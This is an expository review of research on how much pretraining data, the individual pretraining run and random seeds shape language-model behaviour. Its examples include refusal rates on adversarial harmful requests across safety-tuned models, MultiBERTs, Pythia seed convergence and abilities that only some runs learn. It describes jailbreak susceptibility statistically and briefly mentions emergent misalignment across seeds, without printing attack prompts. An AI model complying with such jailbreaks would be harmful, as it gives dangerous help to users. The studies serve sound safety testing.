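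Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used these models to study refusals. They gave each of the 75 pretrained models the same safety training, first on example conversations and then on preferences between answers. They did this twice per model, with different fine-tuning seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 adversarial harmful requests 20 times, with some randomness in word choice. An automatic judge labelled the answers, giving each model a non-refusal rate for each request.

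Because each pretrained model has two fine-tuned copies, the variance of a model's average non-refusal rate splits into three parts.

| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

Complete knowledge of the pretraining corpus would thus explain about half of the variation in how often these models comply, though the true share could be anywhere from an eighth to more than two-thirds. The sample of 25 recipes is small, and the recipes are not very independent because they derive from only five source datasets.

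The judge counted about 53% of the answers as non-refusals, but Chang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that the true figure was nearer 28%. The shares in the table include a correction for this. Without the correction they are 51%, 31% and 18%, so the judge's errors probably affect the shares much less than the overall non-refusal rate.

On the judge's scale, the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's average. So when a developer compares two recipes using one model each, the errors are about as large as the differences between recipes. When the team made every such comparison, 23.4% ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because those averages included the models being compared.

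Using three pretraining runs per recipe, each fine-tuned once, reduces the typical error to 1.99 points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about one comparison in six would still rank the worse recipe higher.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks seem to vary much less between runs than refusal rates do. DataDecide runs on the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.58 points on an average of ten standard benchmarks, while the variance shares imply that the pretraining run alone moves the average non-refusal rate by about 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the benchmark figure comes from the models before safety training, but three runs with similar benchmark scores can clearly differ in how often they refuse.

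### Which requests a model refuses

Two models can comply equally often but with different requests. To compare which requests models complied with, Chang and colleagues correlated the models' non-refusal rates across requests, in pairs, and corrected for the noise of sampling only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
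| Neither | 0.779 |

Two copies of one pretrained model refuse nearly the same requests. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowers the correlation between their refusals by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowers it by another 0.032. The new run therefore has about 5.4 times as large an effect as the change of recipe (95% interval 4.0 to 7.2).

If the effects of the recipe, the pretraining run and the fine-tuning seed are additive, each of these correlations is the share of the variance in a model's pattern that the pair has in common. On that assumption, about 78% of the variance is common to models from all the recipes. The recipe accounts for another 3%, the pretraining run for 17% and the fine-tuning seed for just under 2%.

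Someone who knew the recipe perfectly could account for up to 81% of the variation in one model's non-refusal rates from request to request. Nearly all of that 81% would come from facts that apply equally to the other 24 recipes, such as which requests are hard to recognise as harmful. Of the 22% of variation that distinguishes one model from another, the recipe accounts for about a seventh and the pretraining run for more than three-quarters.

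The part common to all the models may still come from data, since every model had the same safety examples and all the corpora are large general collections of text. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's weak points depend much more on its pretraining run than on its data. Their experiment supports this for differences between these 25 pretraining recipes, but it can't show how much of the common 78% would remain if both the pretraining text and the safety data changed.

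The finding itself looks solid, since the extra correlation from sharing a pretraining run was between 0.145 and 0.209 in every recipe. Replacing the safety examples in the first stage of one recipe's fine-tuning with examples from other public datasets barely changed the figure, from 0.175 to 0.178.

Errors by the judge could have produced the effect, because copies of one pretrained model write nearly identical answers and the judge might make the same mistake on both. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Their labels gave a difference of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same answers. The interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but its size under human labels is uncertain.

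Any two models agree partly because almost every model refuses some requests and almost none refuses others. For 1,212 requests that combine recurring elements, the team estimated the effect of each element and subtracted it. The advantage of sharing a pretraining run then rose from 0.210 to 0.525, so much of what a run contributes is in how its models react to particular combinations of elements rather than in a general weakness.

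These reactions are distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one fine-tuned copy of each of the 75 pretrained models as a reference and tried to match the other copy to it by comparing non-refusal rates. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen requests. They could also identify a model's recipe, but much less reliably. When the model's pretraining run was missing from the reference set, they found the right recipe for 24 of 50 models, compared with about two expected from guessing.

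### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed accounts for the run's share of the variance by pretraining one model twice more with its original seed, code and data. The new runs had the same initial weights and order of training examples as the original. They differed from the original in hardware and software versions, and from each other only through nondeterministic arithmetic on the GPUs.

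The table compares them with the other models on that recipe.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Seed and recipe, but not the run | 0.844 |
| Recipe only | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed removed less than a fifth of the difference between separate runs and copies of one run. The two new runs used the same hardware and software but correlated at 0.851 with each other, so the change of equipment was not the main reason that most of the difference remained.

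In short test runs with the same seed, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed slightly between runs after a single training step. By the end of a full rerun with the same seed, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original and a run with a different seed. Summers and Dinneen had found the same sensitivity to small differences in image classifiers, and the reruns extend that finding to the safety behaviour of a language model.

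Even the small gain from sharing a seed is doubtful. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original, but also at 0.827 and 0.829 with the models from the other two seeds, so most of its advantage over the usual 0.814 did not come from sharing a seed. On harmless requests, same-seed runs correlated less (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

The seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, the team also trained one model with the first run's initial weights and the second run's data order, and another with the reverse.

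| What the two runs share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference compared with sharing neither. The comparison could have missed a small effect, because it used four pretrained models, and leaving out one at a time gives standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for these differences.

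The 17% of the refusal pattern that depends on pretraining therefore comes from the individual run rather than its seed. The researchers learned little more about which requests a model would refuse from the data and seed together than from the data alone. For a developer, keeping the weights of a tested model matters far more than recording its seed.

### BERT pretrained 25 times

In an older collection of models, the variation is split differently between pretraining and fine-tuning. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the base version of BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia text, changing the initial weights and the order of the examples each time. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, then measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer.

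| Test | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| MNLI, ordinary pairs | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment pairs | 88.3% | 81.9% |

All the pairs of models in the table had different fine-tuning seeds. Agreement fell the most on the non-entailment examples in HANS, where the word-overlap shortcuts fail. Accuracy on these examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen had expected the hundred BERTs to vary more if pretraining were repeated too, and this result supports their expectation.

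In percentage points, the pretraining seed has a much larger effect on HANS than on ordinary test examples, as Sellam and colleagues point out, but the proportional increase in disagreement is about the same. When models with different fine-tuning seeds also have different pretraining seeds, disagreement rises from 6.4% to 9.9% on ordinary MNLI pairs and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS's non-entailment pairs. In both cases, about 65% of the final disagreement was there before the pretraining seed changed. HANS magnifies the effects of both the fine-tuning and pretraining seeds, apparently by about the same factor.

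A new fine-tuning seed accounts for most of the disagreement between BERT models but very little of the difference between models in the refusal study. Two differences between the studies could explain this. The fine-tuning seed for BERT sets the random starting weights of a new output layer, whereas in the refusal study it changed only the order of the examples. The BERT comparison also counts single answers, which can flip when a model is close to undecided, whereas the refusal study compares rates with the sampling noise removed.

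The balance reverses for another BERT behaviour, gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues measured how strongly this bias correlated with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, although accuracy stayed at around 63%. When they averaged the bias over five systems for each pretraining seed, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. These rounded figures imply that pretraining accounts for at least about two-thirds of the variance in the averages.

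The design of the pronoun test favours that result, because BERT's own weights stayed frozen and only a small classifier on top of it was trained, so the later seed could affect only that classifier. D'Amour and colleagues also found more variation between pretraining runs than within them on their gender measures. In both cases, the split between pretraining and later variation reflects the whole procedure, including how much of the network the later training can change.

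In the same study, the team also changed the data by continuing to pretrain each of the 25 models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), but the ranges before and after overlapped. If both sets of models had a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs, the data would account for only about 35% of the total variance, or somewhat more if the retrained models varied less, as their narrower range suggests. A change to the data can therefore reliably reduce bias on average and still be a poor guide to which of two individual models is less biased.

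Pretraining 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text lowered the average further, to 0.192. This extra drop has p = 0.005 if the analysis allows only for the choice of pretraining seeds, but p = 0.132 if it also allows for the choice of the 60 occupations in the test. An estimate of a dataset's effect can seem more precise than it is if it treats either the runs or the test questions as fixed.

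### How the choice of comparison changes the shares

The share of variation that data explains is specific to a set of recipes, a behaviour and a measure. Heritability is limited in a similar way, and Chang and colleagues already borrow a term from genetics when they call two copies of one pretrained model "MZ twins", after identical (monozygotic) twins. The share of variation in refusals that data explains depends on how much the corpora differ, just as the share of variation in height that genes explain depends on how much diets differ in the population.

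Average non-refusal rates show how strong this effect is. Suppose models keep varying by 3.44 points around their recipe's average while the spread between recipes changes.

| Standard deviation between recipes (points) | Data share |
|---|---|
| 1.75 | 21% |
| 3.5 (as observed) | 51% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 14 | 94% |

The behaviour of individual runs varies equally in every row. The data share would probably have been much higher if some of the recipes had included thousands of documents about refusing harmful requests, or if the safety data had varied too. Fraser and colleagues found large differences in harmfulness when they changed only the answers in the fine-tuning data. A company's choice between two filters for the same web crawl probably belongs near the top of the table, while the choice of whether to include safety training at all belongs near the bottom.

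The effect of sharing a pretraining run also depends on the type of request. For the recipe the team studied most closely, it raised the correlation by 0.171 on adversarial harmful requests but by only 0.100 on plainly worded ones. The models mostly refuse the plainly worded requests, and the safety examples probably come closer to determining the right response to them.

Data's share of the variation depends most on whether it is measured with rates or individual answers. Data accounts for about half of the differences in how often models comply, but only about a seventh of the differences in which requests they comply with. One reason is that a correlation doesn't change when every request shifts equally. If one recipe raised every request's non-refusal rate by ten points, the average would rise by ten points and the correlation would stay the same.

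Averaging also hides how runs differ on individual requests. Suppose a run's refusal rate on each request deviates from its recipe's norm by 15 points in a random direction, independently of the other requests. Over 3,212 requests, those deviations would move the average by about a quarter of a point. In the actual runs, the average moved by about 2.7 points, so runs must also differ in their overall tendency to refuse.

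Betker's claim that data determines behaviour has reasonable support for averages, such as a benchmark score or an overall refusal rate, when the datasets differ a lot. People who repeat the claim often have such averages in mind. It has much less support for predicting whether a particular model will answer a particular request, which is what safety testers usually want to know. All the models in the refusal study had at most one billion weights, so the run may account for less of the variation in larger models, which would favour Betker's claim.

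### When data changes the spread

The data share measures only how much the dataset changes the average over runs, but a dataset can also change how much the runs differ from each other. Suppose every run of recipe A complies with 50% of adversarial requests, while half the runs of recipe B comply with 20% and the other half with 80%. Both recipes average 50%, so the variance between recipes is zero and so is the data share. Yet a developer training a single model could predict its compliance rate under recipe A but not under recipe B.

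A low data share therefore limits how well data composition predicts a single model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that composition has little effect. If Betker's claim means that data fixes the odds of each behaviour, recipes A and B differ about as much as two recipes with the same average can. Testing that reading requires comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

The same problem arises for single training examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each run as a draw from a distribution of models. They found examples that drastically change the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its average. If removing one document turned recipe A into recipe B, a method that tracks only the average would assign that document no influence.

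Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a new justification for influence functions, a popular way to estimate the effect of an example without retraining the model. The usual justification relies on the loss being convex, roughly bowl-shaped, so that training has only one place to end up. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and researchers have had trouble explaining why influence functions work on neural networks at all. The new derivation doesn't need convexity. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every step of training, and shows that influence functions are its limit within the distributional framework. On this account, influence functions make sense for networks whose runs end in different places, provided one reads the results as statements about a distribution of models.

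Measuring the spread between runs directly takes more runs than most studies include. Three runs are enough for a rough average but, as with the Greek reasoning models, too few for a good estimate of the spread. Chang and colleagues got a reasonably good estimate of the variance between runs by pooling it over 25 recipes. The pooled estimate is good for the typical recipe, but it can't show whether some recipes produce much more consistent models than others.

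## Whether the variation shrinks as models grow

Betker's claim requires the variation between runs to shrink as models grow, but whether it does depends on the measure. Predictions of the next word become more alike with size, at least on average, and average benchmark scores probably do too. Runs can differ more in a particular ability for a while as size increases, because at some sizes only some of them acquire it.

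### What width theory and fine-tuning suggested

In theory, making a network wider should reduce the effect of its initial weights. A layer with many units combines many random starting values, much as a large poll averages over many respondents, and the accidents of each draw partly cancel. Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Description of Generalization with Number of Parameters in Deep Learning*, argued that the part of a trained network's output that depends on its random start shrinks in proportion to

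N^(−1/4)

where N is the number of weights. By this rule, a network 16 times larger has half the spread. The rule concerns typical inputs, and D'Amour and colleagues' result about adversarial shifts in very large networks is a reason not to extend it to unusual ones.

Noise from fine-tuning, however, increased with model size in experiments. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* by comparing BERTs of several sizes on individual test examples. In Jordan's figures for the paraphrase task, the standard deviation of true accuracy was about ten times as large for the large BERT as for the base version. These results don't contradict the theory, which is about networks trained from random weights. Large pretrained networks may be harder to fine-tune stably on a small dataset, in which case a better fine-tuning method could remove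 much of the noise.

### Predictions of the next word

The best evidence on predictions comes from PolyPythias, which van der Wal and colleagues released in 2025. It extends the Pythia family to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most of the runs are unremarkable, but two of the 410-million-weight runs had loss spikes, and Kishino and colleagues excluded them.

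Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten runs at each size and followed them from the first training step to step 128,000. They gave every run the same passages of text, 4,662 tokens in all, and compared the probabilities that the runs assigned to the next token. Their measure of similarity is

convergence = −E[KL(P, Q)]

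where P and Q are the predictions of two runs for the same passage, and the average E covers pairs of runs and passages. The measure is zero when the runs predict exactly the same thing and falls as they move apart. Its course during training has four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | What the models are learning | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Almost nothing, so every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
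| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Rises steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Falls steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | How to use the preceding text better | Rises slowly, faster in larger models |

The runs move apart in the third phase even though each run's predictions keep improving. To see how both can happen, suppose a language has two words and two equally common contexts. The first word follows context A 90% of the time, and the second word follows context B 90% of the time, so the two words are equally common overall.

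| What two runs have learned | Average loss of each run (bits) | Divergence between them (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common the words are | 1.00 | 0 |
| One run knows context A, the other context B | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Both know both contexts | 0.47 | 0 |

In the middle row, both runs have improved, but in different places. They agree again only once both have learned the whole language. A similar process would explain the Pythia results if different runs learn to use different parts of the context first, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not trace which parts each run had learned.

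The models began to reconverge at about the same step as they got better at using distant context. The team measured this improvement by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage when it had seen the previous 400 tokens instead of only the previous 50. Earlier research linked such an improvement to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The team suggests that induction heads may help to stabilise training, but its only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time.

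Size mattered most in the last phase. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and finished about as similar to one another as they had started. Results on a grammar test followed broadly the same phases. The MultiBERTs, which have no saved versions between the start and step 20,000, also diverged and then slowly reconverged.

Comparing divergence at the start and end of training can make the smallest models seem more different at the end than they were. Two untrained models have low divergence because both give every token nearly the same probability, even though the slight variations in those probabilities are unrelated. Two trained models can make many of the same predictions and still have a higher divergence, because each assigns high probability to its predictions and those predictions occasionally differ.

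### Where larger models still differ

The average over all tokens hides a lasting difference between common and rare ones. Runs became alike on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than they began. In the 410-million-weight models, the largest in the study, predictions of nouns were no more alike at the end than at the start, and for some types of noun they were less alike. Predictions of verbs converged somewhat more. The main patterns held in a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, so the difference between function words and nouns isn't just a result of function words being common.

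Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that fit the source of the text perfectly would all make the same predictions. Betker's reasoning is similar, and the faster reconvergence of larger models supports it. But a model sees a rare word in few contexts, so it has less evidence about when to expect that word, and nouns convey much of a sentence's subject matter. Even models with a perfect fit could still differ on inputs that never occur, as in the spam filter example.

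The range of sizes is also narrow, with the largest model having 29 times as many weights as the smallest, and all five are tiny by current standards. Similarity changed fastest while the learning rate was still rising from zero, and the team acknowledges that the rising rate may have affected the phases. The three smallest sizes shared a learning rate and still differed in how far they converged, so differences in learning rate can't fully explain the effect of size.

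### Abilities that only some runs learn

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near zero over a range of sizes and then jump. Some researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent and argue that a model needs a certain size to have them. Others argue that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third explanation. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so if some runs learn the ability and others don't, a plot may happen to show a failure at one size and a success at the next.

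To test this, they trained small transformers on two tasks, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, a model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from one to the other. These models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

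At many sizes, the runs split into those that could handle the longer problems and those that couldn't. The smallest models all failed. For addition, successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in a six-layer model. (An attention head is a unit that lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input.) Beyond that size, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs grew gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high when successes began to outnumber failures.

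Counting accuracy could therefore appear to rise smoothly or suddenly with model size, depending on the seed. With seed 93, it jumped between two neighbouring sizes, and with seed 205 it rose almost in a straight line. The seed numbers themselves are arbitrary, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

The two groups are not simply a product of harsh scoring. The team also scored each run with a continuous measure:

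error = average over test problems of the largest loss on any single token

A single wrong token makes an answer wrong, so this measure responds to the worst token in each answer, but it has no pass/fail threshold. The addition runs still formed two groups. In counting, the failures were more spread out, but the error still showed a visible bump at the model sizes where accuracy split most clearly.

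At the greatest widths and depths, runs agreed on the counting task because the failing group disappeared, but some runs still failed on the addition task. Single-layer networks also agreed on counting. They counted almost perfectly up to the training length, but all failed beyond it, however wide they were.

### Why variation can rise before it falls

A simple formula explains how growth can make runs less alike before it makes them more alike. Suppose a share p of runs succeed and the rest fail, and the average scores of the two groups differ by d. The overall average lies pd above the failures and (1 − p)d below the successes, so the variance between the groups is

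(1 − p)(pd)² + p((1 − p)d)² = p(1 − p)d²

Variation within each group adds to this. The table uses d = 0.8, so a successful run might score 90%, for example, and a failed one 10%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Standard deviation between groups | Chance that two runs differ | Chance that three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 18% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 18% | 73% |

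When p is 0 or 1 the variance is zero, so small models can agree because they all fail and large ones because they all succeed. The variation is greatest somewhere in between, but not necessarily where half the runs succeed, because the gap d can also change as models grow. If half the runs succeed and the gap is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.20. If a larger model succeeds in 80% of runs and its successful runs have improved enough to widen the gap to 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.36.

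The last column shows why this is easy to miss. A researcher with three seeds will usually see them all agree when the success rate is 10% or 90%, and could report that the ability is absent at 10% or dependable at 90%.

The share of successful runs doesn't always rise with size. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The accuracy of successful runs kept rising with width, so the average fell because runs were less likely to succeed. Runs were most likely to fail at intermediate widths, which someone who repeated only the narrowest and widest networks would have missed.

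Emergent misalignment may vary with size in a similar way. The only two open models that showed it with both seeds had 235 and 671 billion weights, but the evidence that the two seeds gave different results at other sizes is weak.

### Multiple-choice questions and syntax

Pretraining large models hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained all the weights further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each new seed gave the replaced layers different starting weights. For the main comparison, they repeated this procedure 80 times per setting.

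When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored almost zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so these copies had not learned to answer with one of the offered letters. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. Once the share passed 20%, every copy answered in the right format. Whether a copy learned the format therefore depended most on the seed when the share was around 10%.

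The larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, showed no failing group at 10%. This is the study's clearest case of a split disappearing in a larger model on data that had produced one. However, the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the difference may partly reflect longer training. The number of runs is also uncertain, because an appendix gives 20 seeds for the larger model's results across mixtures. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

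Runs of the larger model also split into two groups, but at lower shares of MMLU data than runs of the smaller model, and clusters appeared in its loss that were not visible in its accuracy. The loss on general text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. Runs can therefore predict ordinary text almost equally well but differ in whether they can answer a multiple-choice question at all.

These copies shared almost all of their pretraining, so the experiment measures how reliably a damaged model relearns a skill. Full pretraining with a new seed could produce more variation, because the models would share no earlier learning. It could also produce less, because it uses far more data.

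In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, however, larger models varied more across seeds on the question-formation task. The researchers trained 80 transformers per setting, and 90% of the statements the models copied were center-embedded sentences. The three-layer models formed a single group that scored around 70% on sentences where the hierarchical and linear rules differ. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, because they had learned a rule properly but not always the same one, whereas the three-layer models had learned neither rule consistently.

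A larger network can apply a rule more consistently, which makes it easier to see when runs have learned different rules. Whether further growth would make the runs behave more alike depends on whether it also changes which rule they learn. For the multiple-choice format, the training examples contain the right kind of answer, so a model that fails to learn the format has a higher training loss, which a larger model can reduce by learning it. On the question examples, a six-layer network does not get a lower training loss by learning the hierarchical rule instead of another.

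That can't be the full explanation, because the counting examples also don't determine what to do beyond 30 numbers, yet the largest counting networks all succeeded. Size seems to have changed their inductive bias in favour of the general solution. Making models larger can therefore lead them all to the same solution when the data allows several, but it won't necessarily do so, and the solution they share may be the wrong one.

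### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores combine many questions and often several tasks, so much of the variation in single abilities averages out. Scores still vary considerably between seeds at about one billion weights. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Scores differed by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which require retrieving information from a text. HellaSwag scores were fairly stable.

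Test noise could explain some of the smaller differences but is unlikely to explain the largest. Eight draws from a normal distribution typically span almost three standard deviations, so a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.2. Independent errors could produce a spread that large only on a test with about 250 questions or fewer. The scores still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights.

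Every model in that study scored close to chance on questions that required combining two facts, such as a person's birth year and the statement that someone else was born in the same year. Scores were similar across seeds because none of the models could do this. A benchmark that all small models fail can therefore make a training method look more consistent than it will be at a size where some runs succeed.

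Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compare model sizes more directly in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. To test ways of choosing pretraining documents, they applied four methods to each of two large web corpora, producing eight datasets. On each dataset they trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights, using 70 billion tokens and three seeds per combination, for a total of 48 runs. The seed changed the initial weights, dropout and the order of the data, but not which documents the dataset held.

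Three runs per combination are too few to tell from a single dataset whether the spread changed. The spread in the average score over all eleven tasks was smaller for the larger models on six of the eight datasets. Pooling the variances over all eight datasets gives a less noisy estimate.

| Tasks in the average | Pooled standard deviation, 1.34 billion weights (points) | Pooled standard deviation, 3.33 billion weights (points) |
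|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks used to choose the documents | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Four other tasks | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The spread fell by about half. If the runs are independent, a change this large would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01 for the eleven-task average), though the 95% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations is wide (roughly 1.2 to 3.2). Both standard deviations include test noise. If that noise is about equal at the two sizes, the real differences between runs shrank by more than half. Under Geiger and colleagues' rule, the spread would fall by only about 20% for this increase in size, but the rule applies to a network's outputs, not its benchmark scores.

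These small numbers are compatible with the much larger swings Allen-Zhu found. If eleven tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.39 points in their average corresponds to about 1.3 points on a typical task, and scores on that task would span nearly 4 points across eight runs.

In the same results, data's estimated share of the variation rises from about 91% at 1.34 billion weights to about 98% at 3.33 billion. At the smaller size, the variance between the eight datasets' averages is about 1.5 squared points, after subtracting the noise from having only three runs each, and the variance between runs is about 0.15. At the larger size, the figures are about 2.4 and 0.04. Data's share rose partly because the runs became more alike and partly because the datasets' averages moved further apart.

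This is the best support for Betker's claim among the comparisons across sizes, but it applies only to average scores on standard tests. It also depends on the choice of datasets. Some of the selection methods deliberately favoured documents resembling the benchmarks, which probably made the differences between datasets larger than ordinary filters would have.

Refusals show no such decline. In Chang and colleagues' study, the extra correlation from sharing a pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. All three sizes are below the range in which Kim and colleagues saw the spread in scores fall, so the two studies don't conflict. Still, a predictable benchmark average doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour is predictable too.

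### How large the repeated runs get

Repeated pretraining becomes rare above a few billion weights, because the cost limits even teams that set out to study scale. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights to test whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, improves later pretraining on ordinary text. They trained the model with 3 billion weights on one data mixture with and without the warm-up, using three seeds for each. They ran every other configuration once, including all those with 7 billion weights.

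For the single runs, the team instead reported how much scores varied between checkpoints in the second half of training, and called an improvement stable if it exceeded this variation. This is a reasonable check against a lucky checkpoint but not against a lucky run, because all the checkpoints share the same initial weights and much of the same training history. In one of the team's comparisons at 1 billion weights, the model with the warm-up averaged 0.5 points lower than the one without. Two runs of the same method would commonly differ by that much if they varied like the 1.34-billion-weight models in Kim and colleagues. The team's main conclusion is safer because it rests on gains in most of 12 combinations of model size and data.

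Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed in their initialization seed. Zhao and colleagues cite the work as evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can still vary between runs at larger scales. Seven billion weights appears to be about the largest size at which anyone has published repeated full pretraining on the same data. Some seed experiments use larger models, including the 671-billion-weight model in the emergent misalignment study, but they vary the seed only during fine-tuning.

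The main obstacle to testing frontier models is cost. Pretraining is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 17,000 times as much computation as one of the 3-billion-weight models that Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on 21 billion tokens. A company that can pay for such a run twice will usually prefer to train one better model. No developer of a frontier model appears to have released two full pretraining runs on the same data, and outsiders can't make the second run without the corpus and the training code.

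Kim and colleagues also tried their method on a model with 30 billion weights, continuing its pretraining from an existing version. They used only one seed for this experiment, and they caution against reading much into a lead of less than 0.2 points on one benchmark.

Allen-Zhu reports that noise obscured some differences between architectures at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, but that these differences became clear in preliminary experiments with models of 1 to 8 billion weights trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The noise may have shrunk or the differences may have grown, and only repeated runs at the larger scale could distinguish these explanations.

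Extrapolating from small models is especially risky for new abilities. At frontier scale, every run may master counting or the multiple-choice format. But larger models also acquire abilities that all smaller models lacked, and for each of these there may be a range of sizes at which some runs have it and others don't. If so, the average variation over a fixed set of old tests could keep falling while two frontier runs still differed in their newest and least tested abilities.

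## Reducing the variation, or testing for it

Making models larger may not lead different runs to develop the same new abilities, but developers can change the data or the training method so that more runs learn the intended rule. They can also combine several runs, or test them and choose one.

### Adding examples that separate the rules

In the spam filter with two features, one spam email with a suspicious link from a known sender is enough to settle which rule is right, because the two rules fit all the other emails equally well. The share of such emails in the data affects only how quickly the runs agree. The gap between two runs halves in about 140 steps when one email in ten is of this kind, compared with about 14,000 steps when one in a thousand is.

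Adding a few examples is not enough when the shortcut fits the ordinary data better than the intended rule does. Suppose the shortcut, which uses the sender, is right on all 1,000 training emails, and the intended rule, which uses the links, is wrong on 100 of them. A model that minimises its errors will keep the sender rule until the developer adds more than 100 emails on which only the link rule is right.

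The word-overlap shortcut and the correct rule agree on nearly all of MNLI's sentence pairs, so the dataset barely favors one over the other. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested how few added examples BERT needs to learn the correct rule. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled the swapped version as not following from the original. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times on MNLI with 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs added.

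The hundred BERTs trained without such examples averaged 19% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy rose to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405, which is about 0.1% of the training set. An average of 100% leaves almost no room for the runs to differ.

This small number of examples was probably enough because BERT had already learned about word order in pretraining and only had to learn that the task depends on it. Accuracy also rose on sentence types that the team had not added, from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on pairs with prepositional phrases. But it reached only 13% on passive pairs, and it fell on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer.

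This remedy requires the developer to know which rules are competing. Min and colleagues also tried adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels, which requires no knowledge of syntax, but this didn't help. Even a developer who knows the rules may choose the wrong examples. Adding passive sentences to the training data gave only 1% accuracy on the HANS passive pairs, which was lower than the accuracy from adding swapped sentences.

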